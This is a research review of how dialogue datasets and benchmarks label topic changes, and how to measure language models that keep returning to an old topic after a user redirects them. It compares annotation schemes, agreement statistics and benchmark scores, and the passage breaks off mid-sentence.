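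The label for failed transitions could fill this gap, but the guidelines don't define it, and Soni and colleagues don't report how often the annotators used it. It is also unclear whose failure the label would record, because the guidelines allow two readings of the sample dialogue. In the first, turn 3 is a successful transition because the model acknowledges the user's new topic in turn 4 ("Happy to help with the speech!"). The model's return to Lisbon is then the failed transition, because the user refuses to go along with it. In the second, turn 4 doesn't comply with the user's change of topic, so the user's attempt in turn 3 fails and the one in turn 5 succeeds.

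### Major topics and digressions

Konigari, Chand and colleagues (2021), in *Topic Shift Detection for Mixed Initiative Response*, labelled 74 Switchboard conversations in a different way. They divided the talk into 10,525 utterances, each roughly one clause, and gave every utterance one of three labels:

- major topic, for the subject that the conversation began with and mostly stayed on (30% of utterances)
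- minor topic, for a natural digression that is still related to the major topic (45%)
- off-topic, for a complete departure (24%)

Three annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.64. They disagreed mainly over whether a digression was minor or off-topic, and they had been instructed to choose "minor" when in doubt, which inflated that category. Konigari and colleagues then merged the two kinds of digression and trained XLNet to separate the major topic from everything else. Its precision was 84% and its recall was 72%. Some of the improvement over Soni and colleagues' results probably comes from the easier task, because the model did not have to find the exact turn where a new topic began.

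Konigari and colleagues wanted a system that detects when users drift off topic and brings them back. In their demonstration, two callers who are discussing fishing discover that they both come from west Texas, and the system asks, "Do you want to go back to topic of fishing?" Their labels would mark the wedding speech in the sample dialogue as off-topic and the model's question about day one as a return to the major topic. The system would therefore be designed to produce the persistent reply. That might be reasonable for a meeting assistant, but a user who says "instead" is changing the topic deliberately.

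The labels also don't show whether both speakers welcomed a change or only one of them wanted it. Both Texans, for example, were happy to stop talking about fishing. Konigari and colleagues also removed one-word sentences from the data, including many of the replies, such as "Yeah" and "Okay", that people use to accept a new topic or let it end.

### Where the categories come from

Researchers have asked untrained people to mark topic changes since at least 1980, when Planalp and Tracy reported in *Not to Change the Topic But …* that such people could identify them reliably. Planalp and Tracy also classified ways of changing topic by how speakers help listeners connect new information with what came before, and mostly predicted correctly which ways people would judge more competent. Soni and colleagues cite this work to support using untrained annotators.

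The distinction between gradual and abrupt changes comes from conversation analysis, where Jefferson called the gradual kind stepwise. Douglas Maynard showed that new topics often begin when the previous one has run out and the conversation is about to fall silent. In an example from Riou's (2017) *Transitioning to a new topic in American English conversation*, Alina finishes describing the career of one of her husband's colleagues, her listener says only "hm", and Alina then says that she saw the colleague's house the other night. The change of topic is clear from where it occurs, although nothing in her wording marks it.

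Riou divided six fifteen-minute conversations between friends or relatives into 2,606 units that could each stand as a complete turn. She coded 212 as transitions and the rest as continuing the topic. A second coder, working on two of the conversations, agreed with a kappa of 0.73. Riou acknowledges the problem of aborted topics, since almost any turn could have led to a new subject if the other person had picked it up. She therefore looks for evidence that speakers proposed a new topic and that others took it up, ignored it or declined it, but her final coding distinguishes only transition from continuity.

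Button and Casey (1985), in *Topic Nomination and Topic Pursuit*, examined topic proposals case by case. A speaker can nominate a topic by asking about the other person's affairs, such as when their dining room suite will arrive, or by announcing news, such as a minor injury. The other person can cut the topic short with a minimal answer, and the first speaker can then pursue it. In one call, a speaker asks how Tina is and is told she is doing well. The speaker then mentions having heard about Tina's divorce, and the other person eventually reveals that Tina is about to remarry. In another call, Jane asks how Ilene is feeling, and Ilene says she feels fine. Jane asks whether she slept well and remarks that she no longer looks white, but Ilene adds almost nothing, and they say goodbye.

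Jane keeps raising a subject that Ilene has declined to develop, much as the model returned to Lisbon. Few people would object to a friend who asks twice about an illness. A count of pursuits between people would therefore include many cases of ordinary concern, and the reasons for them would need to be judged separately, as they would when counting persistence by models.

Sociologists have turned some of these observations into coding schemes. Okamoto and Smith-Lovin (2001), in *Changing the subject*, developed one for task-oriented discussions and used it to study who suggests topic changes and whose topics the group drops. In groups of six and in pairs, the status people acquired during the conversation mattered more than their gender. *Conversational Shift Work*, a study of conversations between women and men who had not met before, found that most transitions were joint efforts or responses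 to a topic that had run out. Men initiated the few that seemed one-sided.

### Why gradual changes lower agreement

When talk drifts, as from the tiles of Lisbon to builders' prices, two coders may agree that the topic has changed but choose different turns as the boundary. A turn-by-turn kappa penalises them twice, because each coder has a mark that the other lacks. Suppose both find the same eight changes in a 96-turn conversation, place four of them in the same turn and differ by one turn on the other four. They agree on 88 turns out of 96, or 0.917, while chance agreement is 0.847:

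κ = (0.917 − 0.847) / (1 − 0.847) ≈ 0.45

That would count as only moderate agreement, even though the coders view the conversation the same way. Allowing boundaries to differ by a turn would raise agreement to 1. This suits research on how topics develop, but it is risky for measuring persistence, because moving a boundary by one turn can shift responsibility from the user to the model.

Coders can also disagree about how narrowly to define a topic. One may treat recycling programmes as part of recycling, and another as a new topic. Allowing for differences in where coders mark a change does not resolve this disagreement, which resembles the one over minor and off-topic labels in Konigari and colleagues' data. In *Identifying Topic Shift and Topic Shading in Switchboard*, Spillane, Gilmartin and colleagues (2018) set out to mark shifts and gradual "shading" separately, to train a digital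 companion for elderly people. By 2022, Soni's team, which included Spillane, used one label for both.

In *Topical Segmentation*, Kazantseva and Szpakowicz asked 27 people to divide 20 chapters of a novel into topics. Overall agreement was fairly low, but the annotators agreed strongly about where the most prominent shifts were. The paper recommends penalising a program more for missing those shifts. Although the study used a novel rather than conversations, the result suggests that coders would agree better about explicit redirections, such as "Can we work on my wedding speech instead?", than about topic boundaries in general.

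### Written chats and question answering

In *TIAGE*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2021) labelled 500 written conversations from PersonaChat, in which people chatted online based on short profiles. Two of 25 annotators judged only whether the topic changed at each of the 7,861 turns. They were instructed to consider the two turns before and the two after, to help them catch slow changes. Agreement (kappa) was still only 0.48. A rarity of topic changes can't explain the low agreement, because about 22% of turns changed the topic, against about 8% in Switchboard.

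In a set of 100 dialogues, a second annotator found 61% of the topic shifts that the first had labeled. A program that Xie and colleagues trained on the labels did slightly better than the second annotator, with an F1 score of 0.68 against 0.64. When the program had to predict a shift without seeing the turn itself, its score fell to 0.22. These results are for 2021 software, but the disagreement in the labels would affect a stronger program too.

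In many of the shifts, the speaker commented briefly on what the other person had said and then introduced the new topic. Xie and colleagues recommend this pattern to chatbot designers as polite and natural. Turn 4 follows it. *TIAGE* would label both turn 3 and turn 4 as topic shifts, and the labels would not show that the model was undoing the user's change in turn 4.

In *OTTers* (2021), a collection of single turns in which people moved from one topic to another, 79% of the turns bridged the two topics and only 2% switched abruptly. The contributors were trying to connect the topics, so these percentages don't show how often people switch abruptly when they want to get away from a subject.

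TopiOCQA, a 2022 question-answering dataset, makes topic boundaries much clearer by tying topics to Wikipedia articles. *A Survey of the State-of-the-Art in Conversational Question Answering Systems* (2025) reports that the dataset has 3,920 conversations and more than 50,000 question-answer pairs, with an average of 13 turns and four articles per conversation. The questioner sees only titles and section headings, while the answerer can read the articles and follow their links. According to *Learning to Relate to Previous Turns in Conversational Search* (2023), the labels mark whether each question stays on the topic, moves to a new one or returns to an earlier one.

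TopiOCQA's label for returns to an earlier topic is useful, because persisting with a topic often involves going back to it. But only the questioner changes topic in these conversations, and the answerer's job is to follow, so the two never compete over the topic. The data can still be used to build tests of models, and *Beyond Continuity* (2026) derives 625 synthetic sessions from it.

### Newer corpora and logs of chatbot use

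Decker, Tourneur and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, did you mean the doctor?*, are planning a corpus in which people have to negotiate what they are talking about. Pairs exchange text messages about which passenger of a sinking balloon to sacrifice, while software secretly swaps words such as "doctor" and "pilot". In a pilot study with 18 pairs, the swaps led people to discuss what their partners meant. Deleting words worked less well, because participants got around it with digits and extra spaces. The planned recordings would show disputes over the current topic, but these would mostly resemble conversational repair, because the software causes them by creating misunderstandings.

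Researchers also use language models to label topic changes. *Def-DTS* (2025) instructs a model to first decide whether an utterance comments, answers, develops a topic, introduces a related one or changes the subject completely. Only the last two count as shifts. This makes the reasons for a label easier to check, but the labels describe what an utterance does and don't record whether the other speaker accepts it.

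Logs of chatbot use are more directly relevant to the problem. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) uses a language model to label conversations from WildChat, LMSYS and ShareGPT. One set of labels describes whether a user's follow-up extends the preceding task, retries or revises it, asks for a variant, or makes a completely new request. In the sample dialogue, turn 3 would be a new request and turn 5 probably a retry. These labels could help locate redirections, but they don't record what the model did next.

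*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) does link attempts to steer a conversation to the responses they get, but it measures whether users follow ChatGPT rather than whether ChatGPT follows users. The dataset contains about 825,000 turns from 300 ChatGPT users who donated their histories from December 2022 to January 2026. GPT-4o judged whether each ChatGPT reply ended with a follow-up question or a request for information, and whether the user went along with it. Users went along in 18.3% of turns and didn't in 24.6%. The other 57.1% had no such question or request. Users therefore followed about 43% of ChatGPT's attempts to steer.

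On a sample of 262 turns, two human annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.83, but GPT-4o's labels were correct only 75% of the time, so the split between followed and unfollowed suggestions is approximate. The scheme would label both offers in the sample dialogue, in turns 2 and 4, as suggestions that the user didn't follow.

| Source | Size | Unit | Labels | Agreement (kappa) | Does a machine take part? | Is the person changing topic marked? |
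|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soni and colleagues | 215 conversations | Sentence | Transition, failed transition, start, end, greeting or goodbye | 0.64, on five conversations | No | Yes, transitions counted by speaker |
| Konigari and colleagues | 74 conversations | Clause | Major, minor, off-topic | 0.64 | No | No |
| Riou | 6 conversations | Possible complete turn | Transition, continuity | 0.73, on two conversations | No | Through the speaker of the unit |
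| Xie and colleagues | 500 conversations | Turn | Shift, no shift | 0.48 | No | Through the speaker of the turn |
| TopiOCQA | 3,920 conversations | Question | Shift, return, no switch | Topics follow articles | No | Always the questioner |
| *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* | Three collections of logs | User's follow-up | Extension, retry, variant, new request | Labels by a language model | Yes | Only the user |
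| Karnam and colleagues | About 138,000 conversations | Model's reply and user's next message | Suggestion followed, not followed, absent | 0.83, on 262 turns | Yes | Only the model's suggestions |

### Recording attempts and responses

None of these corpora records both a user's attempt to change the topic and the model's response. Okamoto and Smith-Lovin's work on lost topics comes closest for conversations between people, and Karnam and colleagues' labels come closest for conversations with a machine. Corpora of repair and classroom uptake also link turns to responses, but repair concerns misunderstanding and uptake concerns how teachers use pupils' answers.

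An extra layer of annotation could supply the missing information. For each attempt, coders would record four things:

- the attempt itself, including its turn, its speaker, and whether it changes the topic, corrects the course or ends the conversation
- the target topic, along with the topic the speaker wants to leave
- the response in the next turn, which may follow, keep to the old topic, do both, refuse, or ask what the speaker meant
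- any later return to the old topic, and who started it

The target topic is necessary because a model can leave the old subject without moving to the one the user asked for. If the model had replied to turn 3 by offering to choose wedding music, it would have dropped Lisbon but not helped with the speech. For a goodbye, the target is the end of the conversation.

| | First attempt | Second attempt |
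|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Turn 3, user changes topic | Turn 5, user changes topic |
| Topic to leave | Lisbon | Lisbon |
| Target topic | Wedding speech | Wedding speech |
| Response in the next turn | Turn 4 accepts the speech and returns to Lisbon | Turn 6 asks only about the speech |
| Later return to the old topic | None in turn 6 | Unknown, because the dialogue ends |
| Result | Persistence | Yielding |

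The unknown entry matters when transcripts differ in length, so coders should note how many model turns they could observe after each attempt. They should also exclude cases where the user returns to the earlier topic. If the user asks in turn 9 whether the castle is open on Mondays, the model's answer about Lisbon doesn't count as persistence.

Coder agreement would need testing for each field, and finding the attempts may be harder than coding the responses. Howe (1991), in *Collaboration on Topic Change in Conversation*, found that speakers negotiate the end of a topic over several turns, using summaries, acknowledgements, repetition, laughter and pauses. A user who replies "Nice, thanks" to the offer of a day plan may be hinting that they want to move on, or may just be polite. Coders could mark such possible hints separately from explicit attempts and report a rate for each, so that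 uncertain cases don't affect the main figure.

Researchers could start with less work by using existing logs. They could select follow-ups labelled as new requests or retries, then check whether the model's next reply contains a suggestion about the old task. This would find cases like turn 4, but it would miss a user who says only "stop" or "that's all". Human coders would still need to check the selection, because a labelling program that is wrong a quarter of the time could easily produce more false cases of persistence than there are real ones.

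## A test of whether models drop old context when the user changes topic

Researchers can join two unrelated conversations to create a topic change at a known point, rather than search logs for topic changes. Sinha and three colleagues at Netflix did this in *Beyond Continuity*, published in May 2026, to test ten language models from 2024 and 2025.

### How the test works

The conversations came from TopiOCQA, the Wikipedia question-answering dataset, and from Multi-Session Chat, which consists of small talk between people playing assigned characters, or personas. To build a session, the researchers took the first two to four user messages of one conversation, with the replies, and added up to six from the start of another. They labelled the first user message after the join a "pivot" (a new topic) and every other user message a "refine" (more of the same topic). They used three settings:

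- a plain join, with nothing to mark the change
- a join with a cue phrase, such as "switching gears" or "on a different note", in front of the pivot
- a join at a chosen position, anywhere from the second user message to the twentieth

At each user message after the first, the model received the conversation so far and returned an answer of at most 40 words, a label (pivot or refine), and a list of the earlier messages it considered relevant. At a pivot, the correct list is empty because everything earlier belongs to a different conversation.

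Sinha and colleagues scored the labels and the lists. For the labels they used F1, which for pivots is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

To score the lists, they introduced the over-carry rate, the share of pivots at which the model lists at least one earlier message. Suppose a test contains ten pivots, and a model labels eight of them correctly but also labels four refine messages as pivots. Its F1 is 16 / (16 + 4 + 2) ≈ 0.73. If it gives a non-empty list at eight of the ten pivots, its over-carry rate is 0.8. The rate does not depend on the labels, so a model that labelled all ten pivots correctly could still score 0.8. A list with one old message also counts the same as a list of all of them.

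### Results for the ten models

These are the results for plain joins.

| Model | Year | Type | Wikipedia questions: F1 | Wikipedia questions: over-carry | Persona chats: F1 | Persona chats: over-carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 2025 | Open | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | Open | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | 2024 | Open | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
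| Phi-4 | 2024 | Open | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | Closed | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | Closed | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 2025 | Open, reasoning | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | Closed, reasoning | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | Closed, reasoning | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| o3 | 2025 | Closed, reasoning | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.31 |

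A model can do well on one score and badly on the other. On the persona chats, GPT-4o-mini had the best F1 of any model (0.81) and the worst possible over-carry rate (1.00). On the Wikipedia questions, Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 of 0.62 and an over-carry rate of 0.88. Phi-4 had a poor F1 but almost never over-carried.

All ten models over-carried old context more on the persona chats. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because small talk sounds similar from one conversation to the next, and because training has led models to maintain continuity in it. The second reason is a guess, since they did not examine training.

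F1 alone doesn't show whether a model missed pivots or raised false alarms, but the F1 scores for pivots and for refine messages together do. If *a* is the pivot F1 divided by one minus itself, and *b* is the same for refine messages, then

share of messages labelled wrongly = 2 / (2 + *a* + *b*)

share that are correctly labelled pivots = *a* / (2 + *a* + *b*)

On the Wikipedia questions, Phi-4's F1 scores were 0.367 for pivots and 0.731 for other messages. If these scores were pooled over all messages, Phi-4 labelled about 38% of messages wrongly and correctly labelled another 10.9% as pivots. The test had 625 sessions and 5,700 scored messages, so if each session had one pivot, 11.0% of messages were pivots. Phi-4 therefore found nearly all of them, and almost all its errors were false alarms. Sinha and colleagues say it missed many pivots, which is inconsistent with their scores. They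 also say Mistral 7B strongly preferred continuity, but its scores imply that it labelled about nine in ten messages as pivots. The assumptions of pooled scores and one pivot per session seem safe, because the share of messages correctly labelled as pivots is also 10.9% for Mistral, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, as expected if they too found nearly every pivot.

By the same method, Llama found about eight in ten pivots on the Wikipedia questions. It listed old messages at 88% of pivots, so it must have found the pivot and still listed old messages at least roughly two thirds of the time. On the persona chats, o3 found only about seven in ten pivots and listed old messages at 31%. It may have listed them mainly at the pivots it missed, which would be a different fault from Llama's.

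Some of the false alarms may be correct, because TopiOCQA conversations contain natural topic changes, all of which the answer key labels as refines. A model that defined topics more narrowly than the key does would lose points for flagging those changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 matched the key almost perfectly, so it was at least possible to tell the joins from the natural changes.

### Cue phrases, reasoning and late pivots

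Cue phrases raised every model's pivot F1. Llama gained the most, from 0.55 to 0.77 on the persona chats, but its over-carry rate there barely moved (0.95 to 0.93). Gemma's over-carry rate on the Wikipedia questions rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.84. The cues reduced over-carry more in models that already had low rates, roughly halving the persona-chat rates of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Sinha and colleagues say that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini benefited most because they follow instructions well, but neither gained more than 0.04 in F1. The cues also appeared only at real pivots, so a model could have done well by treating the phrase itself as proof of a pivot, even though users sometimes say "on a different note" and then ask about the same trip.

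The evidence that reasoning reduces over-carry is weaker than the averages suggest. All four reasoning models had over-carry rates of 0.03 or less on the Wikipedia questions, but so did GPT-4o and Phi-4, which are not reasoning models. On the persona chats, GPT-4o over-carried less than any reasoning model. The reasoning models also differ from the others in size and developer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Running the same model with reasoning on and off would isolate it.

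Late pivots lowered F1 for most models, steeply for those without reasoning and more gradually for those with it. Sinha and colleagues interpret this as a bias against noticing late changes. Part of the decline could be arithmetic, because a later pivot comes after more refine messages, each of which can produce a false alarm. A model that finds every pivot and wrongly flags one refine message in ten would have an F1 of 0.91 if the pivot is the second user message and two more follow, but 0.50 if the pivot is the twentieth and two more follow. False alarms don't affect recall, the share of pivots found. Sinha and colleagues report that GPT-4o's recall fell for later pivots, so the effect is probably real for that model. The over-carry rate doesn't depend on the number of refine messages either, and it fluctuated with position instead of rising steadily.

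### Scoring the sample dialogue

In the sample dialogue, turn 3 ("Can we work on my wedding speech instead?") is a pivot, and a model would earn a point for labelling it as one. It would then have to list the earlier messages that are relevant. If it lists none but writes turn 4 as its answer ("Happy to help with the speech! First, shall we settle day one in Lisbon?"), its over-carry rate is zero, the best possible, even though the answer goes back to Lisbon. If it lists turn 1 but answers "How long should it be?", its rate is 1.0, the worst possible, even though the answer moves on to the speech as the user asked.

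This happens because the test never scores the answers. The model lists what it treats as relevant, but that list may not match what affects its reply. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that they left out answer quality. The over-carry rate is therefore evidence about one possible cause of persistence, but how much that cause affects replies is unknown.

Turn 5, "Leave Lisbon. Help me with the speech", causes a different problem because it changes the topic but also continues the request in turn 3. If the key called it a pivot, a model that listed turn 3 would be marked as over-carrying for remembering what the user wanted. Sinha and colleagues concede that two labels can't capture partial changes of topic. The joined sessions avoid this problem because no user in them has to repeat a request.

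Joined conversations also lack most features of a real redirection. The user never rejects the old topic, corrects the model or says goodbye. People wrote the earlier replies, so unlike the model in turn 2, the model has no open offer of its own. In the persona chats, the "user" also becomes a different person at the join. The instructions warn models that the persona may change, but in ordinary use it would be sensible to assume that the user is still the same person.

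The empty list is also the wrong answer for many real changes of topic. If the wedding were in Lisbon, a good speech might mention the city. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives a more serious example. A user complains of cat hair on the couch and, more than 40 turns later, asks which flowers to buy. Lilies are poisonous to cats, so a model that had dropped the earlier topic might give dangerous advice. Because the over-carry rate covers only pivots whose correct list is empty, a model that always returned an empty list would get a perfect score.

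### Finding topic boundaries automatically

Joined conversations may also be an unfair test of programs that detect topic changes. Many of these programs convert each utterance into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and mark a boundary where neighbouring utterances differ most. Others learn from labelled examples or ask a language model to find the boundaries. *CobSeg* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares many such methods on joined dialogues and on *TIAGE*, the written chats in which annotators marked natural topic changes. The table gives F1 as a percentage.

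| Method | Joined dialogues | Natural topic changes |
|---|---|---|
| CobSeg, trained on labelled boundaries | 98.4 | 54.4 |
| *Def-DTS*, which prompts a language model | 97.9 | 69.9 |
| Random boundaries | 40.7 | 42.8 |

Both methods find joins almost perfectly but are much worse at finding natural topic changes, where the trained program beats random guessing by only 12 points. Some of that gap comes from the labels, since *TIAGE*'s annotators agreed only moderately with each other. Even so, a high score on joined conversations is poor evidence that a model will notice when a real user changes the subject.

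*When F1 Fails* (Coen, 2025) shows that F1 also depends on how many boundaries a program marks. Coen counted a boundary as correct if it fell within one position of the annotated one. On *TIAGE*, random boundaries scored 0.66 when there were the right number of them. TextTiling, a classic method that looks for changes in vocabulary, scored 0.63 because it marked nearly twice as many boundaries as the annotators. Adjusting the threshold for marking a boundary changed the scores more than switching methods did. Coen recommends reporting the number of boundaries with any F1 score, which would also have made Phi-4's false alarms obvious.

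Missing a topic change may matter less than these scores suggest. *CompCQR* (2026) used language models to rewrite questions for a search engine and measured how well the engine then retrieved the right passage. At the natural topic changes in TopiOCQA, GPT-4.1-mini did slightly better than elsewhere, while Llama 3.1 8B, the same model that over-carried at 88% of the joined pivots, did slightly worse. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, but a model can apparently list irrelevant messages and still write a usable search query.

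A boundary detector could help measure persistence by locating turn 3. It would be less useful for turn 4, which resembles both the turn about Lisbon before it and the turn about the speech. A similarity-based method would probably treat that reply as a smooth continuation.

### Accuracy after a change of task

Some researchers measure the effect of old context by the mistakes it causes. In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) gave models six solved examples of one task, then a question from another. They compared the models' accuracy on the question with and without the examples. The examples included the correct answers, so a model couldn't be misled by its own earlier errors.

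The effect of switching tasks depended heavily on the target task. On multiple-choice algebra questions, six examples of summarising news lowered accuracy by 8% for GPT-4, 10% for GPT-3.5, 19% for Llama 2 7B and 23% for Mistral 7B. The GPT-3.5 figure varied by about 11 points either way, so it may be noise. Six examples of classifying film reviews raised Mistral 7B's algebra accuracy by 12%. When the target task was classifying film reviews, all but one of the changes after a switch were smaller than 3%. All four models are now several generations old.

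Gupta and colleagues also proposed a sensitivity score that requires no correct answers:

τ = average of log [ P(*r* | *u*) / P(*r* | *u*, *h*) ]

Here *u* is the user's new message, *h* is the earlier conversation, and *r* is the reply the model would give to the message alone. A positive τ means the history made that reply less likely. When the topic changed from film reviews to algebra, τ was 9.91 for Llama 2 and 0.83 for Mistral. Calculating τ requires access to the models' probabilities, which wasn't available for the two GPT models.

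Comparing replies with and without the history is useful for studying persistence. A model that received only turn 3 would not offer to plan day one in Lisbon, so that offer must come from the earlier turns. But τ would also be positive if the history changed the reply for a good reason, such as an earlier mention of a cat in the house. Accuracy can miss persistence, because turn 4 contains no false statement and a wedding speech has no correct answer to check. A model could therefore persist after every redirection without losing a point.

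There is some disagreement about the right baseline. Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026), in *Multimodal Task Interference*, argue that comparing a history with no history mixes the effect of switching tasks with the effect of having a longer prompt. They compare a history of another task with an equally long history of the same task:

switch cost = 100 × (score after switch − score after same task) / score after same task

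With three earlier examples, GPT-4.1-mini lost 30% when the task changed from text to images but only 3% in the other direction. This baseline also has a drawback, because examples of the same task show the model what kind of answer to give, and some of the measured drop comes from losing that help. Reporting both baselines would show how much of the drop this explains.

### Keywords that outlast their turn

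Researchers can also measure persistence from vocabulary alone. Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, had eight models produce 4,400 group chats and compared them with two collections of human chats. They used the program KeyBERT to pick out the keywords in each utterance and weight them by importance. For each keyword, they added up its weights and divided by the number of utterances in the chat. They then grouped the keywords by the turn in which they first appeared.

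Keywords from the first seven turns kept more weight in the model-generated chats than in the human ones. In one example, somebody mentioned a park in the first turn, and the others kept talking about picnics and relaxing there. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, gave less weight to first-turn keywords than the other models.

The models were talking to each other and none tried to change the subject, so this finding doesn't show a failure to yield. The instructions also told each participant to consider the chat's assigned topic, which partly explains why the models stayed on it. Still, the finding suggests that conversations between models don't drift from topic to topic as human conversations ordinarily do. A simulated user might therefore be a poor substitute for a real one in a test of topic changes.

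In the sample dialogue, "Lisbon" appears in three of six turns. If the model had yielded in turn 4, the word would have appeared in one of four. If each appearance has equal weight, the keyword's score is 0.50 with persistence and 0.25 without. The score is correctly higher when the model persists, but one of the two extra mentions is the user's own "Leave Lisbon".

### Tests that score the replies

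A few recent tests examine what the model says after a topic change. *WeMusic-Agent* (2025) uses a ten-point scale to rate how a music recommendation assistant handles topic shifts. To get the top score, a reply must commit fully to the new topic. Scores of 4 to 6 allow some leftovers from the old one, and the lowest band includes "persistently reverting to the previous topic". That is close to persistence, although the lowest band is meant for systems that failed to detect the shift. In turn 4, the model detects the shift and returns to the old topic anyway, so two raters could reasonably place the reply in different bands. The earlier *MT-Bench-101* (2024) includes a topic-shift task among its 13 tasks for multi-turn dialogue.

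Other tests examine how models use old material when the user has not just tried to change topic. *OP-Bench* (2026) checks whether an assistant brings stored facts about the user into its answers to unrelated questions. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) adds cases where the information is out of date or the user has explicitly removed it. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026), GPT-4o rated how closely models' final answers followed their previous ones after new instructions. Most followed them closely, and to about the same degree whether the earlier material was good or bad. This resembles failing to accept a correction more than failing to change topic.

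Users of spoken models can redirect the conversation while the model is still talking. Chang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering*, tested models that listen and speak at the same time. They asked an open-ended question, waited for the model to start answering, and interrupted with something like "Submarine flies in the clouds, right?" A model that misses the first word can't answer sensibly, because that word carries the meaning. One of the models, PersonaPlex, answered correctly only 28% of the time. Its internal activity took about 0.6 seconds to change from a pattern typical of speaking to one typical of listening. When Chang and colleagues pushed it towards the listening pattern at the moment of interruption, accuracy rose to 45%. Spoken models may therefore sometimes persist with the old topic because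 they missed the start of the redirection, which a text-based test would not reveal.

Automatic scores for general dialogue quality can penalise a model for following the user to a new topic. *SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) builds a graph of the people, things and claims mentioned in a conversation and lowers a reply's consistency score if its content has few links to what came before. The paper lists "topic drift" as a failure to detect. The score also includes relevance to the current message, which would favour a reply that turns promptly to the speech. But the consistency part could reward turn 4 for mentioning Lisbon again, so anyone using such a score should examine replies to redirections separately.

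Ye and colleagues ran the most demanding recent test of whether models use the right parts of a long conversation. They wrote 209 Chinese dialogues of 12 to 76 turns, fixed the correct answers, then inserted irrelevant topics and checked that the answers hadn't changed. Some tasks require the model to remember a passing remark, as in the cat example, and others require it to drop a price or rule that the user has since revised. GPT-5.5 did best among 22 configurations of recent models, but it met every requirement in only 41.1% of its responses. The failures include many kinds of error, so this result doesn't separately measure how often models return to an abandoned topic.

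Combining the two designs would give a better test of persistence. Sinha and colleagues' joins supply a known number of topic changes, and their models have already written an answer of up to 40 words at each one. Coders could check how often those answers return to the earlier conversation and compare that with the over-carry rate. Adding topic changes where an earlier detail still matters would stop a model from scoring well by ignoring everything the user said earlier.

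## A test of how models respond to "never mind" and "got it"

A model can also keep discussing a topic after the user drops it without naming another. In *NC-Bench*, Moore, An and colleagues (2026) tested how models reply when a user says "got it" or "never mind". They scored each reply by the action it performs, such as answering, acknowledging or apologising, and largely ignored whether its content was true.

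The benchmark, from January 2026, draws on the IBM Natural Conversation Framework, a library of over 120 patterns from conversation analysis. A pattern is a series of actions that can occur in a conversation on any subject, such as a question, an answer, a request to repeat it, and the repetition. In the sequence-closer pattern, the user accepts an answer with "got it", "thanks", "haha" or "oh well". In the sequence-abort pattern, the user cancels a request with "never mind" or "forget it".

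An abort such as "never mind" is a redirection, because the user withdraws their request. A closer such as "got it" is more ambiguous, because the user might welcome another detail. Unlike a goodbye, neither ends the whole conversation.

### From transcript to score

Moore and colleagues prepared 20 short conversations for each of these patterns in each of three sets:

- the basic set, with everyday conversations
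- the retrieval set, in which the model answers from a Wikipedia passage
- the complex-request set, in which the model plays a role such as a salesman and has to collect certain details from the customer

The model received each conversation without its last assistant turn and wrote that turn itself. A second language model, Mistral Large, then labelled every sentence of the reply with an action from a fixed list. The reply scored 1 if its label was acceptable for that conversation's pattern and 0 otherwise.

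In one conversation, the model plays a used-car salesman who has to ask about body type, fuel and price. The customer wants an electric sedan for under thirty thousand, the salesman has none, and the customer writes "Never mind." The model passes if it replies "Okay" and fails if it writes a paragraph on the merits of electric sedans, even if the paragraph is accurate.

Searching for set phrases would be quicker but unreliable. In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a list of 19 cues to detect repair in language models' replies. Agreement between the list and a language-model judge was barely above chance, with kappas of 0.01 to 0.03.

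### Scores for six small models

The models are small, with two to eight billion parameters, and date from 2024 and 2025. The table shows the percentage of replies that passed.

| Model | Closer, basic | Closer, retrieval | Closer, complex | Abort, basic | Abort, retrieval | Abort, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 2B | 85 | 60 | 75 | 95 | 100 | 95 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 85 | 90 | 60 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
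| Llama 3.2 3B | 55 | 45 | 60 | 45 | 20 | 70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60 | 60 | 50 | 65 | 60 | 95 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 100 | 100 | 60 | 95 | 85 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 80 | 90 |

All six models passed at least 95% of the plain questions in the basic set, so the low scores don't come from a general inability to follow the conversation. The models that did badly on closers and aborts tended to elaborate on their previous answer.

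The overall scores in the six-model results contain an error. In the basic set, every overall score matches what the model would get if all paraphrasing items were counted as failed. The same is true of the Llama and Qwen scores in the retrieval set, but not the Granite scores. Moore and colleagues therefore name Granite 8B the best model on the retrieval set, with 78%, but averaging the scores for the separate patterns gives Qwen 3B 86% and Qwen 7B 85%. The error doesn't affect the scores for closers and aborts.

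### Which differences survive

Twenty items leave a lot of room for luck. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true pass rate when a model passes a share *p* of *n* items:

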